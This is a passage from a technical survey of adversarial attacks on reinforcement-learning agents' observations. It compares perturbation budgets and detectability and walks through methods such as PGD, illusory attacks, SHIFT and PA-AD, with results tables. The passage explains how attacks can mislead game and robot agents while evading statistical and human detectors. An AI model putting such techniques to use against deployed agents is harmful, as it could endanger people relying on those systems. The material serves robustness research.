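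An attacker who relies on fractions of a pixel level must alter the frame inside the agent's own program, after the system last stores it as whole numbers and before it reaches the network's first layer. Tampering with the camera, the cable or a saved frame would not work. An attacker with access to that program could probably overwrite the chosen action directly, so the result at ε = 0.001 is better evidence of the network's sensitivity than of a practical threat.

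Rounding also affects larger budgets. At ε = 0.01, the budget is 2.55 levels, so an attacker confined to whole levels can change a pixel value by at most two. A program that rounds to the nearest level may change it by three, which exceeds the limit.

The smallest budget that fits into an ordinary image file is one level, or 1/255, and it can be enough to defeat an agent. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used PGD with this budget to make an undefended PPO agent lose every point in Pong, where it won every point without the attack.

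### Why equal budgets can differ

Many networks normalise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, a budget of 0.01 in normalised units allows a change of 0.0025 before normalisation, or 0.64 grey levels. The same budget applied directly on the 0–1 scale allows 2.55 grey levels. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* sets its limits in raw sensor units, and its largest budget is 0.2 in three tasks and 0.007 in a driving simulator. A reader can't tell from these numbers alone which victim faced the stronger attack.

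Resizing affects ℓ2 budgets more than ℓ∞ budgets. If each pixel of the small picture is an average of screen pixels, it can't change by more than the largest change among them. An ℓ∞ budget on the screen therefore remains an upper limit after resizing, although changes in opposite directions may cancel. An ℓ2 budget does not carry over in this way. Brightening all 100,800 values of an Atari frame by 0.01 has an ℓ2 norm of 3.17, but the same change to the 84 by 84 picture has a norm of only 0.84. On the original screen, a budget of 0.84 would allow a uniform brightening of just 0.0026.

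Frame stacking also affects what a budget allows. With the same budget, an attacker who can revise each frame's perturbation at every decision can do more than one who can alter only incoming frames. Under ℓ2, it also matters whether the limit applies to each frame or to the whole stack of four. If it applies to the stack and the attacker spreads the change evenly, each frame gets half as much as it would under a per-frame limit. Sun and colleagues do not stack frames, so their perturbations cover 7,056 values instead of 28,224.

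Finally, the limit may apply to each frame or to the whole episode, a distinction that *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) draws in its account of earlier work. In an episode of 1,000 frames with an ℓ2 limit of B per frame, the squared norms can add up to 1,000B². If the limit applies only to that total, the attacker can perturb just ten frames, each with a perturbation of norm 10B.

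### Measuring the damage

Most papers report the average return under attack, but the scale of returns depends on the game. Sun and colleagues' undefended agents score 21 in Pong, 34 in Freeway and 13,500 in Road Runner.

Dividing the drop in return by the clean return makes games easier to compare, as long as scores can't be negative. In Pong, a fall from 21 to 0 counts as a 100% loss even though the agent still wins as many points as it loses, and a fall to −21 counts as 200%. Dividing by the distance between the clean return and the worst possible return gives 50% and 100% for the same two falls. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a similar scale but take the strongest attack in the comparison as the lower end, so adding a stronger attack changes the other attacks' scores.

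An average return can be misleading when an attack's effect varies widely between runs. In the shooting game Doom, Sun and colleagues attacked a defended agent and reported a mean return of −31 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 206. An undisturbed agent scores about 75, and complete failures end below −300. The attacked agent probably performed almost normally in some runs and failed completely in others.

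Totals can also be misleading when an attack changes the length of an episode. The robotics paper measures damage by the number of safety violations. Suppose a robot under a weak attack violates a limit in 10% of 300 steps, for a total of 30 violations. A stronger attack causes violations in half of all steps but makes the robot crash after 40 steps, so the total is only 20. To expose such cases, the paper also reports violations per step and how often episodes end early.

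An attack's measured effect can depend heavily on the budget chosen. The resistant Pong agent in Tekgul and Marchal's tests won every point at ε = 0.01 and lost most or all of them at 0.02. Plotting return against ε, as Huang and colleagues do for every game and algorithm, shows where such a drop begins.

Another common measure is the percentage of steps at which the agent acts differently on the perturbed frame than it would on the clean one. This measure has the same scale in every game, and each episode provides hundreds of data points, but it doesn't show how much each changed action matters.

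A hypothetical delivery robot makes 100 decisions per trip. It makes 98 of them on an open floor, where the wrong action reduces its return by 0.1, and the other two beside a staircase, where the wrong action reduces it by 20.

| Attack | Actions changed | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| On the open floor | 60% | 6 |
| Beside the staircase | 2% | 40 |

For an agent without memory that always takes its preferred action, an exact identity connects the two measures. Let a*ₜ be the action the agent would have taken in state sₜ without the attack, and aₜ the action it took under attack. The expected loss of return is

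V(s₀) − Ṽ(s₀) = E Σₜ γᵗ [Q(sₜ, a*ₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The average is over attacked episodes, and Q is the true value of each action if the agent then continues undisturbed. Only steps with a changed action contribute to the sum. The share of changed actions counts these steps, but the lost return also includes how much value the agent loses at each one.

In real tests, too, one attack can change fewer actions than another but lower the return more. When Sun and colleagues rotated each frame by one degree, a defended Freeway agent changed 26.9% of its actions and had an average return of 27.2. One of their own attacks changed only 22.8% of the actions but lowered the return to 21.8.

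### Small norms and human perception

Researchers usually justify a norm budget as a stand-in for whether a change is noticeable. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) split that assumption into two claims, that a small norm is necessary for two images to look alike and that it is sufficient. The first would require all pairs of images that look alike to be close in norm, and the second would require all pairs that are close in norm to look alike.

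Earlier work on rotated and shifted images had already refuted the first claim. In one example, a slightly transformed photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog, but almost all of its 3,072 values have changed, at least one by 0.87 or more on the 0–1 scale.

To test the second claim, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to label small images of digits or objects. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw perturbed images that fooled a classifier but were not designed to mislead people. A third saw images within a similar distance of the originals that were designed to mislead both the classifier and people. To make this third set, a researcher edited the digits by hand for ℓ0, and a gradient attack for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ aimed to lower the images' structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. The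 table gives the share of correct labels.

| Limit on the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the classifier | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: about 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Keeping the norm within these limits therefore does not ensure that people still recognise the object, but the limits are large. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 allows a change of 25 grey levels, and an ℓ2 norm of 6 spread evenly over a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels changes each value by about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits, and nothing in the study suggests that a change of one level would mislead anyone. The test also measures only whether people recognise the object, which they can do despite obvious noise, so an attack can pass it and still look suspicious.

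### Rotation, blur and brightness

If two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, an attacker doesn't have to stay inside a norm ball. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested natural-looking changes on game-playing agents. According to Sun and colleagues, these include changing the brightness and contrast, blurring, rotating, and shifting the whole picture. These changes require no gradients, because the attacker applies the same change whatever the network's weights.

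Shifting a thin white line on a black background by one pixel changes some pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0, so the change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. Training an agent to resist changes of up to 1/255 per pixel does not guarantee that it will resist this shift.

Sun and colleagues repeated these attacks on three Pong agents. One, SA-DQN, was trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist norm-bounded perturbations. Another, DMBP, uses a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step, to reconstruct the true frame from recent history before the agent acts. All three score about 21 without an attack.

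| Change | Undefended DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by one degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Small shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

SA-DQN withstands much of the change in brightness but loses nearly every point under a rotation that a loose camera mount could cause. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes evidence that certified adversarial training, which SA-DQN uses, limits how well agents generalise.

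DMBP does much better, even though its diffusion model learned only from clean frames. When Sun and colleagues also trained it on randomly rotated and shifted frames, it scored 20 under a three-degree rotation. They dispute that the larger changes are imperceptible, since a person can easily see a three-degree turn of a Pong screen. They consider it a more serious weakness that these changes leave the ball in the same position relative to the paddles, so a defence can still recover the information it needs.

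### Consistency over time

Someone monitoring an agent usually has no unperturbed frame to compare with the one the agent sees, but can check whether each frame is consistent with the ones before it. A ball that jumps across the screen reveals the attack even if the perturbation has a small norm. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limit how detectable the whole sequence of frames is.

Let ρ be the probability distribution of the sequences of observations and actions that the agent experiences without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under an adversary ν. An illusory attack minimises the agent's expected return subject to

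KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ η

where η is a detectability threshold. The KL divergence limits how reliably any statistical test can distinguish attacked episodes from normal ones. If it is zero, no test based on these sequences does better than guessing, and Franzmeyer and colleagues call the attack perfect.

Their simplest example has two possible starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent observes the state, takes one action and receives a reward. An ordinary adversary always shows the wrong state and reduces the expected return from 1 to 0. The agent then observes the first state in 2/3 of episodes instead of 1/3, so anyone who counts how often each state appears will eventually detect the attack.

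In a perfect illusory attack, the adversary always misreports the first state but misreports the second only half the time. The agent observes the first state only when the adversary misreports the second, which happens with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The agent therefore observes each state as often as it does in normal play. Its expected return is 1/6, and the attacker does less damage than it could if it didn't have to avoid detection.

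In longer tasks, the attacker can show the agent a false starting state and then use the real dynamics and the agent's own actions to simulate what would follow. Each observation is then consistent with the last, although the simulated episode may differ greatly from the real one. Franzmeyer and colleagues also train adversaries by reinforcement learning, with a penalty that grows when the sequence becomes too detectable.

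Franzmeyer and colleagues tested earlier attacks and trained illusory attacks on four simulated control tasks, against a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector flagged the earlier attacks in nearly every episode but rarely flagged the illusory ones. When the researchers counted the damage in flagged episodes as zero, the earlier attacks scored close to zero and the illusory attacks scored highest. This adjusted score is useful if detection triggers an effective response, such as an emergency stop.

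The comparison favours the new attack somewhat, because Franzmeyer and colleagues set its threshold according to the sensitivity of the same detector. They also asked ten people to judge videos of two tasks. The participants readily identified earlier attacks as suspicious, but their judgements of illusory attacks did not differ significantly from their judgements of normal videos. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

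The attack also requires a good model of the environment and assumes that the agent has no independent source of information, such as a true reward signal. The tested observations have at most 17 values, and Sun and colleagues say the method does not scale to images.

### Changing what the frame shows

Sun and colleagues propose SHIFT, an attack that produces whole false frames without a norm budget. They argue that norm-bounded attacks can barely alter what a frame means, and that recent defences look strong mainly because they were tested against such attacks.

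By their definition, a perturbed frame has changed its meaning if the nearest valid frame, measured by ℓ2 distance, is no longer the true one. Valid frames are those the environment can produce. Suppose two valid frames differ only in whether a car is present, and the car's pixels are 150 grey levels brighter than the road. To make the false frame the nearer one, the attacker must shift those pixels towards it by more than 75 levels on average. A budget of 15 levels is far too small for that, but it could suffice for an object with a contrast below 30 levels, such as a pedestrian in fog. The argument is therefore strongest for scenes with clear outlines.

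SHIFT uses a diffusion model that the attacker trains on recordings from the undisturbed environment. The model learns to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During an attack, SHIFT starts from random noise and repeats three operations:

1. The diffusion model removes some of the noise, guided by the history.
2. The attacker moves the image against the gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)), so that the agent's response becomes worse in the true state s.
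3. A second gradient step makes the image look more ordinary to an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs frames and does so poorly when a frame is unlike those in its training data.

The second operation uses the corrected critic loss of Zhang and colleagues, so SHIFT still needs white-box access to the victim. However, the diffusion model and the autoencoder replace the norm ball as limits on the image. The attacker can reuse both networks against other agents in the same environment.

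SHIFT comes in two versions. SHIFT-O bases each frame on the true history and makes local changes, such as removing a pedestrian from a crossing or adding a car. SHIFT-I bases each frame on the false history the agent has already observed, so, like an illusory attack, it can build up an imaginary episode in which the car has passed the crossing.

The table compares attacks on a Freeway agent defended by DP-DQN, which uses a diffusion model to estimate which true states a frame could have come from. PA-AD is a norm-bounded attack that uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction of each perturbation.

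| Attack | Average return | Actions changed | Autoencoder error | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.997 |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 0.746 |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% | 6.06 | 0.589 |
| Rotation by one degree | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.990 |

Raising PGD's budget fifteenfold lowers the agent's score by only one more point, and SHIFT does far more damage. In the AirSim driving simulator, SHIFT-I reduced the scores of agents with diffusion-based defences to between 4.8 and 6.2 when it perturbed every frame. An undefended agent normally scores 40.3 there.

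Sun and colleagues report score reductions of more than 50% in various environments, but this doesn't hold for every defence. On Freeway, SA-DQN kept 19.4 points under the strongest version of the attack, 43% below the undefended agent's clean score of 34.1. SA-DQN's own loss could be even smaller, because defended agents may start with lower clean scores, which the main results don't include.

The low autoencoder error is weak evidence that SHIFT's frames look real, because the attack itself lowers that error. SSIM can miss changes in what an image shows. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between portraits of two different people, but only 0.87 between one of those portraits and a noisy copy of it. Removing one small car from a frame barely changes an average over the whole picture, even if that car is the only thing the agent needs to avoid.

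Separate detectors provide better evidence. Two measured how much each frame differed from the one before. Both flagged PGD at 15/255 but missed it at 1/255, although they flagged MinBest, an attack that lowers the score of the agent's best action, at 1/255. Two attacks with the same budget can therefore differ in how easily a detector finds them. Both detectors also missed the rotation and SHIFT. Another detector, trained to recognise images from diffusion models, flagged more than 95% of frames that a diffusion model produced without attack guidance, but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's. A detector trained on SHIFT's frames might do better.

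This freedom requires more computation. Producing one SHIFT frame takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as a ten-step PGD attack on the same machine. Sun and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. That speed would allow five decisions a second, but an Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame makes fifteen.

They also see a trade-off among three goals: changing the meaning of a frame, staying consistent with what the agent has observed, and staying close to the true sequence of states. SHIFT-O's vanishing pedestrian is inconsistent with the agent's earlier observations. SHIFT-I's imaginary episode is consistent with them, but a single glimpse of the real scene would expose it. Norm-bounded attacks with small budgets stay consistent with earlier observations and close to the true states, but they don't change the meaning of a frame.

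### The case for norms

Unless PGD took the diffusion-based defence into account when computing its gradients, the comparison with PGD does not support the conclusion that the norm ball is what limits the older attacks. Norm-bounded attacks with a budget of about five grey levels have defeated a different defence, the one behind Tekgul and Marchal's resistant Pong agent.

Changing the meaning of a frame also changes what we can conclude from a failure. If SHIFT-O removes a pedestrian, even a perfect driver with only that camera would drive on, because that is the right response to the frame it receives. If the false frame and its history look genuine, better training of the network can't solve the problem, though a second sensor might. When a change of one grey level makes an agent miss the ball, the ball is still plainly visible in the frame, so the fault lies in the network. Small budgets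 are useful for finding such faults because they leave the correct action unchanged.

Goodfellow (2018) makes a related argument about classifiers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He considers norms convenient to implement and to study mathematically, but finds some better than others at ensuring that an image keeps its correct label. In his example, a handwritten 7 and a 9 are only 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance, while changing every pixel of a digit by 0.25 leaves it readable but moves it an ℓ2 distance of 7. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distances are 0.996 and 0.25, so the change from 7 to 9 is correctly the larger one.

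A norm is also exact. Two laboratories that compute the ℓ∞ norm of the same perturbation in the same units get the same number, while an autoencoder's error depends on its training. Even SHIFT's definitions of realism and meaning rely on ℓ2 distances to a set of valid frames that nobody can list in full. Readers can therefore use norm budgets to compare papers that state their scale, point of entry and treatment of stacked frames.

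An ℓ∞ ball also makes robustness easier to prove. It gives every pixel a lower and an upper bound, from which an evaluator can calculate bounds on the network's outputs, layer by layer. No comparably routine method exists for the set of all frames that look realistic. A proof from these bounds covers only perturbations inside the ball, and a one-degree rotation normally lies far outside it.

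## Attacks planned over a whole episode

An attacker who uses FGSM or PGD solves a separate problem for every frame. Such an attack is myopic because it ignores where the agent's action leads and what the attacker could do once the agent gets there.

### The junction and the bridge

Suppose a robot comes to a junction with three routes to its goal. Its Q-values are 10 for the direct path, 8 for a bridge and 6 for a detour. A myopic attacker forces the action with the lowest Q-value, the detour, and the robot gets a return of 6. An attacker who plans ahead forces the bridge, then perturbs the next frame so that the robot steps off the edge and gets a return of −10.

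The robot's Q-values are correct, and the bridge is worth 8 if the robot crosses it undisturbed. But the attacker needs the bridge's value under continued attack, which is −10. The total lost return is still the sum of the losses from each changed action. Taking the bridge loses 10 − 8 = 2 at the junction and 8 − (−10) = 18 one step later, while taking the detour loses 4 at the junction and nothing afterwards.

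An untargeted attack could do more harm here by accident, because it pushes the robot mainly toward the runner-up, the bridge, and may then push it off the edge on the next frame. A loss that does less harm on a single frame can therefore do more harm over an episode.

The best attack also depends on the perturbation budget. A robot on a bridge strongly prefers to keep walking, and if the budget is too small to change its action, the robot crosses and collects 8. The detour would then have been the better choice for the attacker. To plan well, an attacker must know which actions it will be able to force later within the budget.

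In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) sort earlier attacks on observations into four types and prove that each type can miss the strongest attack in some environments.

### Choosing which frames to attack

The simplest way to take the episode into account is to choose when to attack. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song studied an A3C agent that plays Pong from 42 by 42 pixel greyscale images. When they perturbed every frame, FGSM succeeded at ε = 0.001. Random noise between 0 and β had little effect for β up to 0.02 but severely degraded the agent's play from 0.05, so the noise had to be more than 20 times as large as the FGSM perturbation to be effective. The linear argument predicts a factor of √1,764 = 42 for an image of this size, but it assumes noise that darkens pixels as often as it brightens them, and this noise only brightened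 them.

Kos and Song then tried perturbing only every tenth frame. This was not very effective, evidently because the agent could recover from an isolated perturbation. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reuse cuts the computation by nine tenths, but the attacker still alters every frame.

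To reduce that number, Kos and Song used the agent's own estimate of V, the expected return from the current state. They perturbed a frame only if V on the clean frame exceeded 1.4, reasoning that the agent is then close to a reward. This method made about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage than perturbing every tenth frame, which made 125.

A high V does not guarantee that the next action matters, however. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will win the point whatever it does, even though V is high. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the importance of the action more directly. They start from an optimisation problem in which the attacker chooses a perturbation δₜ for each step and a switch bₜ, equal to 0 or 1, that determines whether to apply it. The attacker minimises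 the return while using at most Γ perturbations. An episode of L steps allows 2^L settings of the switches, and each choice changes the later observations, so they replace the exact problem with a rule. In their strategically timed attack, the attacker perturbs a frame if

c(s) = maxₐ π(a | s) − minₐ π(a | s)

is at least a threshold β. A policy that gives all actions similar probabilities has a small c, which suggests that the choice hardly matters. In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle and rises when the agent must move to meet it.

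For a DQN, Lin and colleagues convert Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1, so the rule, like the cross-entropy loss, depends on reward scale. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1, multiplying all rewards by ten raises c from 0.48 to 0.99. An attacker with β = 0.5 would then perturb this frame instead of skipping it.

On the chosen frames, Lin and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner method to make the agent take its least preferred action. They measured distance with the ℓ∞ norm and stopped the search once the distance fell below 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels. They attacked DQN and A3C agents playing Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

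That 25% comes from trying many thresholds and recording the lowest attack rate that matched the full attack. An attacker with a single episode would have to fix β in advance and might choose badly. DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents in most of the games, with Pong as the exception. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents are more robust, but the difference could also arise because the A3C agents sample their actions.

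Later tests on world-model agents in *ARB4WM* used fixed schedules instead, and early or frequent perturbations did the most harm.

At the junction, the rule would correctly select a frame worth attacking. But the attacker would aim for the least preferred action, the detour, so good timing alone wouldn't lead the robot to the bridge.

### Luring the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also proposed the enchanting attack, in which the attacker picks a target state, such as a collision with an obstacle, and tries to bring the agent there within H steps. The attacker needs a video prediction model, a network that predicts a future frame from the current one and a sequence of actions. Training this model requires recordings of the environment but no information about the victim.

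1. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences of length H and uses the model to predict where each one ends.
2. The attacker keeps the 400 sequences whose predicted final frames are closest to the target in ℓ2 distance, samples new sequences that resemble them, and repeats this several times.
3. A Carlini–Wagner perturbation makes the agent take the first action of the best sequence.
4. The environment moves on, and the attacker makes a new plan from the new state.

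Planning again after every step lets the attacker recover if the agent ignores a perturbation or the prediction was wrong.

To test the attack without choosing targets by hand, Lin and colleagues saved the game at ten points in an episode. From each point, they took H random actions and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved game and ran the attack. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

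These targets are probably easier than the ones a real attacker would choose. Random actions often cancel out, so the agent may end up close to where it started, and much of an Atari frame is fixed background that adds nothing to the distance. The study also doesn't report how often an undisturbed agent would have come within the same distance of the target. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can steer an agent for a few dozen steps, but it doesn't show that an attacker can cause a disastrous outcome 70% of the time.

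The method also requires someone to specify the disastrous state to target, so an attacker who wants the lowest possible return has to work out which state leads to it.

### The strongest adversary for a fixed agent

In their 2020 paper on the state-adversarial decision process, Zhang and colleagues showed that this attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The victim's policy π is fixed, so from the attacker's side it is just another part of the environment. Let Ṽ(s) now be the lowest expected return that any attacker within the budget can leave the agent from state s. It satisfies

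Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′)]

For every false observation ŝ that the budget allows, the attacker adds the expected reward at this step to the discounted return from the next state onward, assuming the attack continues optimally. Ṽ(s) is the smallest of these totals.

This attack differs from the myopic attack, which minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), only in the Ṽ on the right of the equation. The myopic attack uses V there, the return without any further attack.

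An evaluator can solve the equation by starting from any guess for Ṽ, computing the right-hand side for every state, and using the results as the next guess. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, about 69 sweeps are enough to halve the error. The table shows these sweeps for the robot, without discounting, starting from the values without an attack and assuming that the attacker can force any action.

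| | Value on the bridge | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 10 |
| After one sweep | −10 | 6, by the detour |
| After two sweeps | −10 | −10, by the bridge |

The first sweep gives the myopic result because it models an attacker who perturbs one frame and then stops. By the second sweep, the bridge's lower value has propagated to the junction.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 at a goal and −1 each time it enters a trap, and the adversary may report the agent's position as an adjacent cell. Without an adversary, the agent walks straight to the goal. The optimal adversary keeps it walking into a trap forever, so the penalties add up without limit.

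This agent looks up its action in a table instead of using a neural network, so the attack can't exploit an oversensitive network. The weakness is in the policy, which is excellent if the agent knows its position but terrible if the position is off by one cell. Many attacks on Atari agents instead exploit the network by making it extract the wrong position for the ball from an almost unchanged picture. A planned attack can exploit both weaknesses.

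The equation assumes that the agent's action depends only on the current observation. If the agent has a memory, two situations with the same true state can call for different perturbations, because the agent remembers different things. The state in the adversary's problem must then include the contents of that memory. The same applies to stacked frames if the adversary can alter only the newest one, because the older frames still contain earlier perturbations.

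### Learning to produce a whole observation

An Atari game has too many states to list, and each state s has too many images in B(s). Zhang and colleagues therefore train a second neural network as the adversary in their 2021 paper. It receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which is then projected to fit within the budget. The adversary's reward at each step is the negative of the victim's, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the adversary to maximize its total reward.

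This attack needs no gradients from the victim, because the attacker only has to run the victim many times under attack and record its rewards. On two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, earlier attacks made the victim stop moving, while the learned adversary made it run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative return.

These robots observe 111 and 17 numbers. An Atari observation has 28,224, and the adversary would have to choose all of them at every step. The reward for that choice is a single number, which doesn't show which pixels helped. Sun and colleagues trained such an adversary on Atari games and found that it did about as much damage as random noise.

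The same difficulty limits the use of learned adversaries for training robust agents. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out that training the agent and its adversary alternately doubles the number of interactions with the environment, and that the method is hard to apply to observations as large as Atari frames.

### Dividing the work between a director and an actor

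Sun and colleagues avoid the problem with PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), an attack that learns how to change the victim's action probabilities and uses a gradient search to choose the pixels. A false observation affects the environment only through those probabilities, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions.

1. The director, a learned policy, receives the true state and picks a direction d. This is a list with one number per action, all between −1 and 1, that adds up to zero because one action can gain probability only if others lose it.
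2. The actor searches B(s) for the observation ŝ that moves the victim's action probabilities as far as possible in that direction. In this method, the actor is an optimisation procedure and has nothing to learn.
3. The victim acts on ŝ, and the environment moves to its next state.
4. The director receives the negative of the victim's reward and updates its policy.

The actor maximises ‖π(ŝ) − π(s)‖ subject to π(ŝ) − π(s) pointing in the direction d. Few perturbations meet this constraint exactly, so in practice the actor replaces it with a penalty and solves the problem approximately.

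The procedure is simpler for a DQN, which always takes its preferred action. The director names a target action â, and the actor maximises the target's lead over the best alternative:

π(â | ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a | ŝ)

This is a standard targeted attack, except that the director has learned which target works best over the whole episode. In the robot example, it would learn to choose the bridge.

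PA-AD requires more access than PGD, which needs only the victim's weights and the current frame. The attacker needs the weights to run PA-AD's actor, and many attacked episodes with visible rewards to train its director.

### Why the actor pushes as far as it can

The director chooses only a direction, not a distance. To justify this, Sun and colleagues consider the set of policies that an attacker can turn the victim's policy into. A policy is on the outermost boundary of this set if the attacker can't push the action probabilities any further from the original ones in the same direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest attacks produces a policy on this boundary.

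This is because expected return changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one action to another. Suppose the robot at the junction samples its action, with probabilities of 0.8 for the direct path, 0.1 for the bridge and 0.1 for the detour. While the attack continues, these actions have expected returns of 10, −10 and 6, so the overall expected return is 7.6.

| Probability moved from the direct path | Return if it goes to the bridge | Return if it goes to the detour |
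|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.5 | −2.4 | 5.6 |

If a small shift in some direction lowers the return, a larger shift in the same direction lowers it further, so the director doesn't need to learn how far to shift. The exception is a state where every possible change would help the agent, for instance when the agent is already about to make its worst mistake. In that case, the attacker should leave the observation unchanged.

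The distance in the theorem is between action probabilities. The observation that changes these probabilities the most does not necessarily use the whole pixel budget, just as a larger FGSM step can overshoot.

A second theorem states that the director and actor together produce the strongest attack within the budget if the director is optimal and the actor solves its problem exactly. Neither condition holds in practice, so a return measured under PA-AD is not a proven worst case.

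### PA-AD on Atari games

Sun and colleagues tested the attack on DQN agents and on agents trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C. The table gives average returns over 1,000 episodes, with ℓ∞ budgets on the 0–1 scale. Korkmaz's momentum attack lowers the probability of the preferred action. The lowest-Q attack pushes the agent toward the worst action. It needs Q-values, so it doesn't apply to A2C. The whole-image adversary had as many training steps as PA-AD.

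| Victim and game | ε | No attack | Momentum | Lowest Q | Maximal action difference | Whole-image adversary | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 14 | 15 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Road Runner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 36,074 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 15 | 22 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 5,718 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
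| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 938 | 869 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 88 | 130 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | – | 304 | 353 | 44 |
| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 179 | – | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | – | 18 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 940 | – | 1,482 | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 134 | – | 196 | 260 | 71 |
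| A2C, Road Runner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 5,410 | – | 31,856 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD produces the lowest return in every row. Its lead over the best myopic attack is large in Boxing, Alien and Road Runner, but in Seaquest the momentum attack lowers the DQN agent's return just as much. In Pong, the DQN agent loses every point at a budget of 0.0002, a twentieth of a grey level. All but two of the budgets are below half a grey level, and rounding to 8 bits would erase perturbations that small.

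Planning may not account for all of PA-AD's lead. The lowest-Q attack also picks a target action on each frame, but it always targets the worst one, even when the budget is too small to force it. In six of the seven DQN games, it did less damage than the momentum attack, which aims for any change of action. PA-AD's director learns from experience which targets the actor can reach, and this would help even without planning beyond the current frame. An evaluator could separate the two effects by training a director with a discount factor of zero on the immediate loss in Q-value.

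Which attack works better also depends on the size of the observation. On HalfCheetah, where the agent observes 17 values, the adversary that produces whole observations did slightly better than PA-AD, reducing the agent's return to −660 compared with −356. On Ant, where the agent observes 111 values, PA-AD did better, reducing the return to −2,580 compared with −872.

PA-AD remains a standard of comparison. *SEBA* (2025) attacks pixel-based agents without access to their weights. It lowered a Rainbow agent's score from 34 to 10 on Freeway and from 8,858 to 982 on Alien, but PA-AD did the most damage over three Atari games. Training PA-AD took 2 million interactions with the environment, while *SEBA* took 80,000 plus 400,000 queries to the victim agent.

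### Using the history of the attack

A director that receives only the current state has no record of how it perturbed earlier frames. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) considers this a weakness. Its attack, AAT, uses a transformer, a network that processes sequences, to generate each perturbation from the states, actions and perturbations of the last 5, 10 and 20 steps.

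AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks, made for example with FGSM. From these, the attacker fits two value networks and computes an advantage A for each perturbation, an estimate of how much more harm it does in the long run than is typical in that situation. Such estimates can be far too high for rare situations, so the attacker uses

A / (1 + λ|A|)

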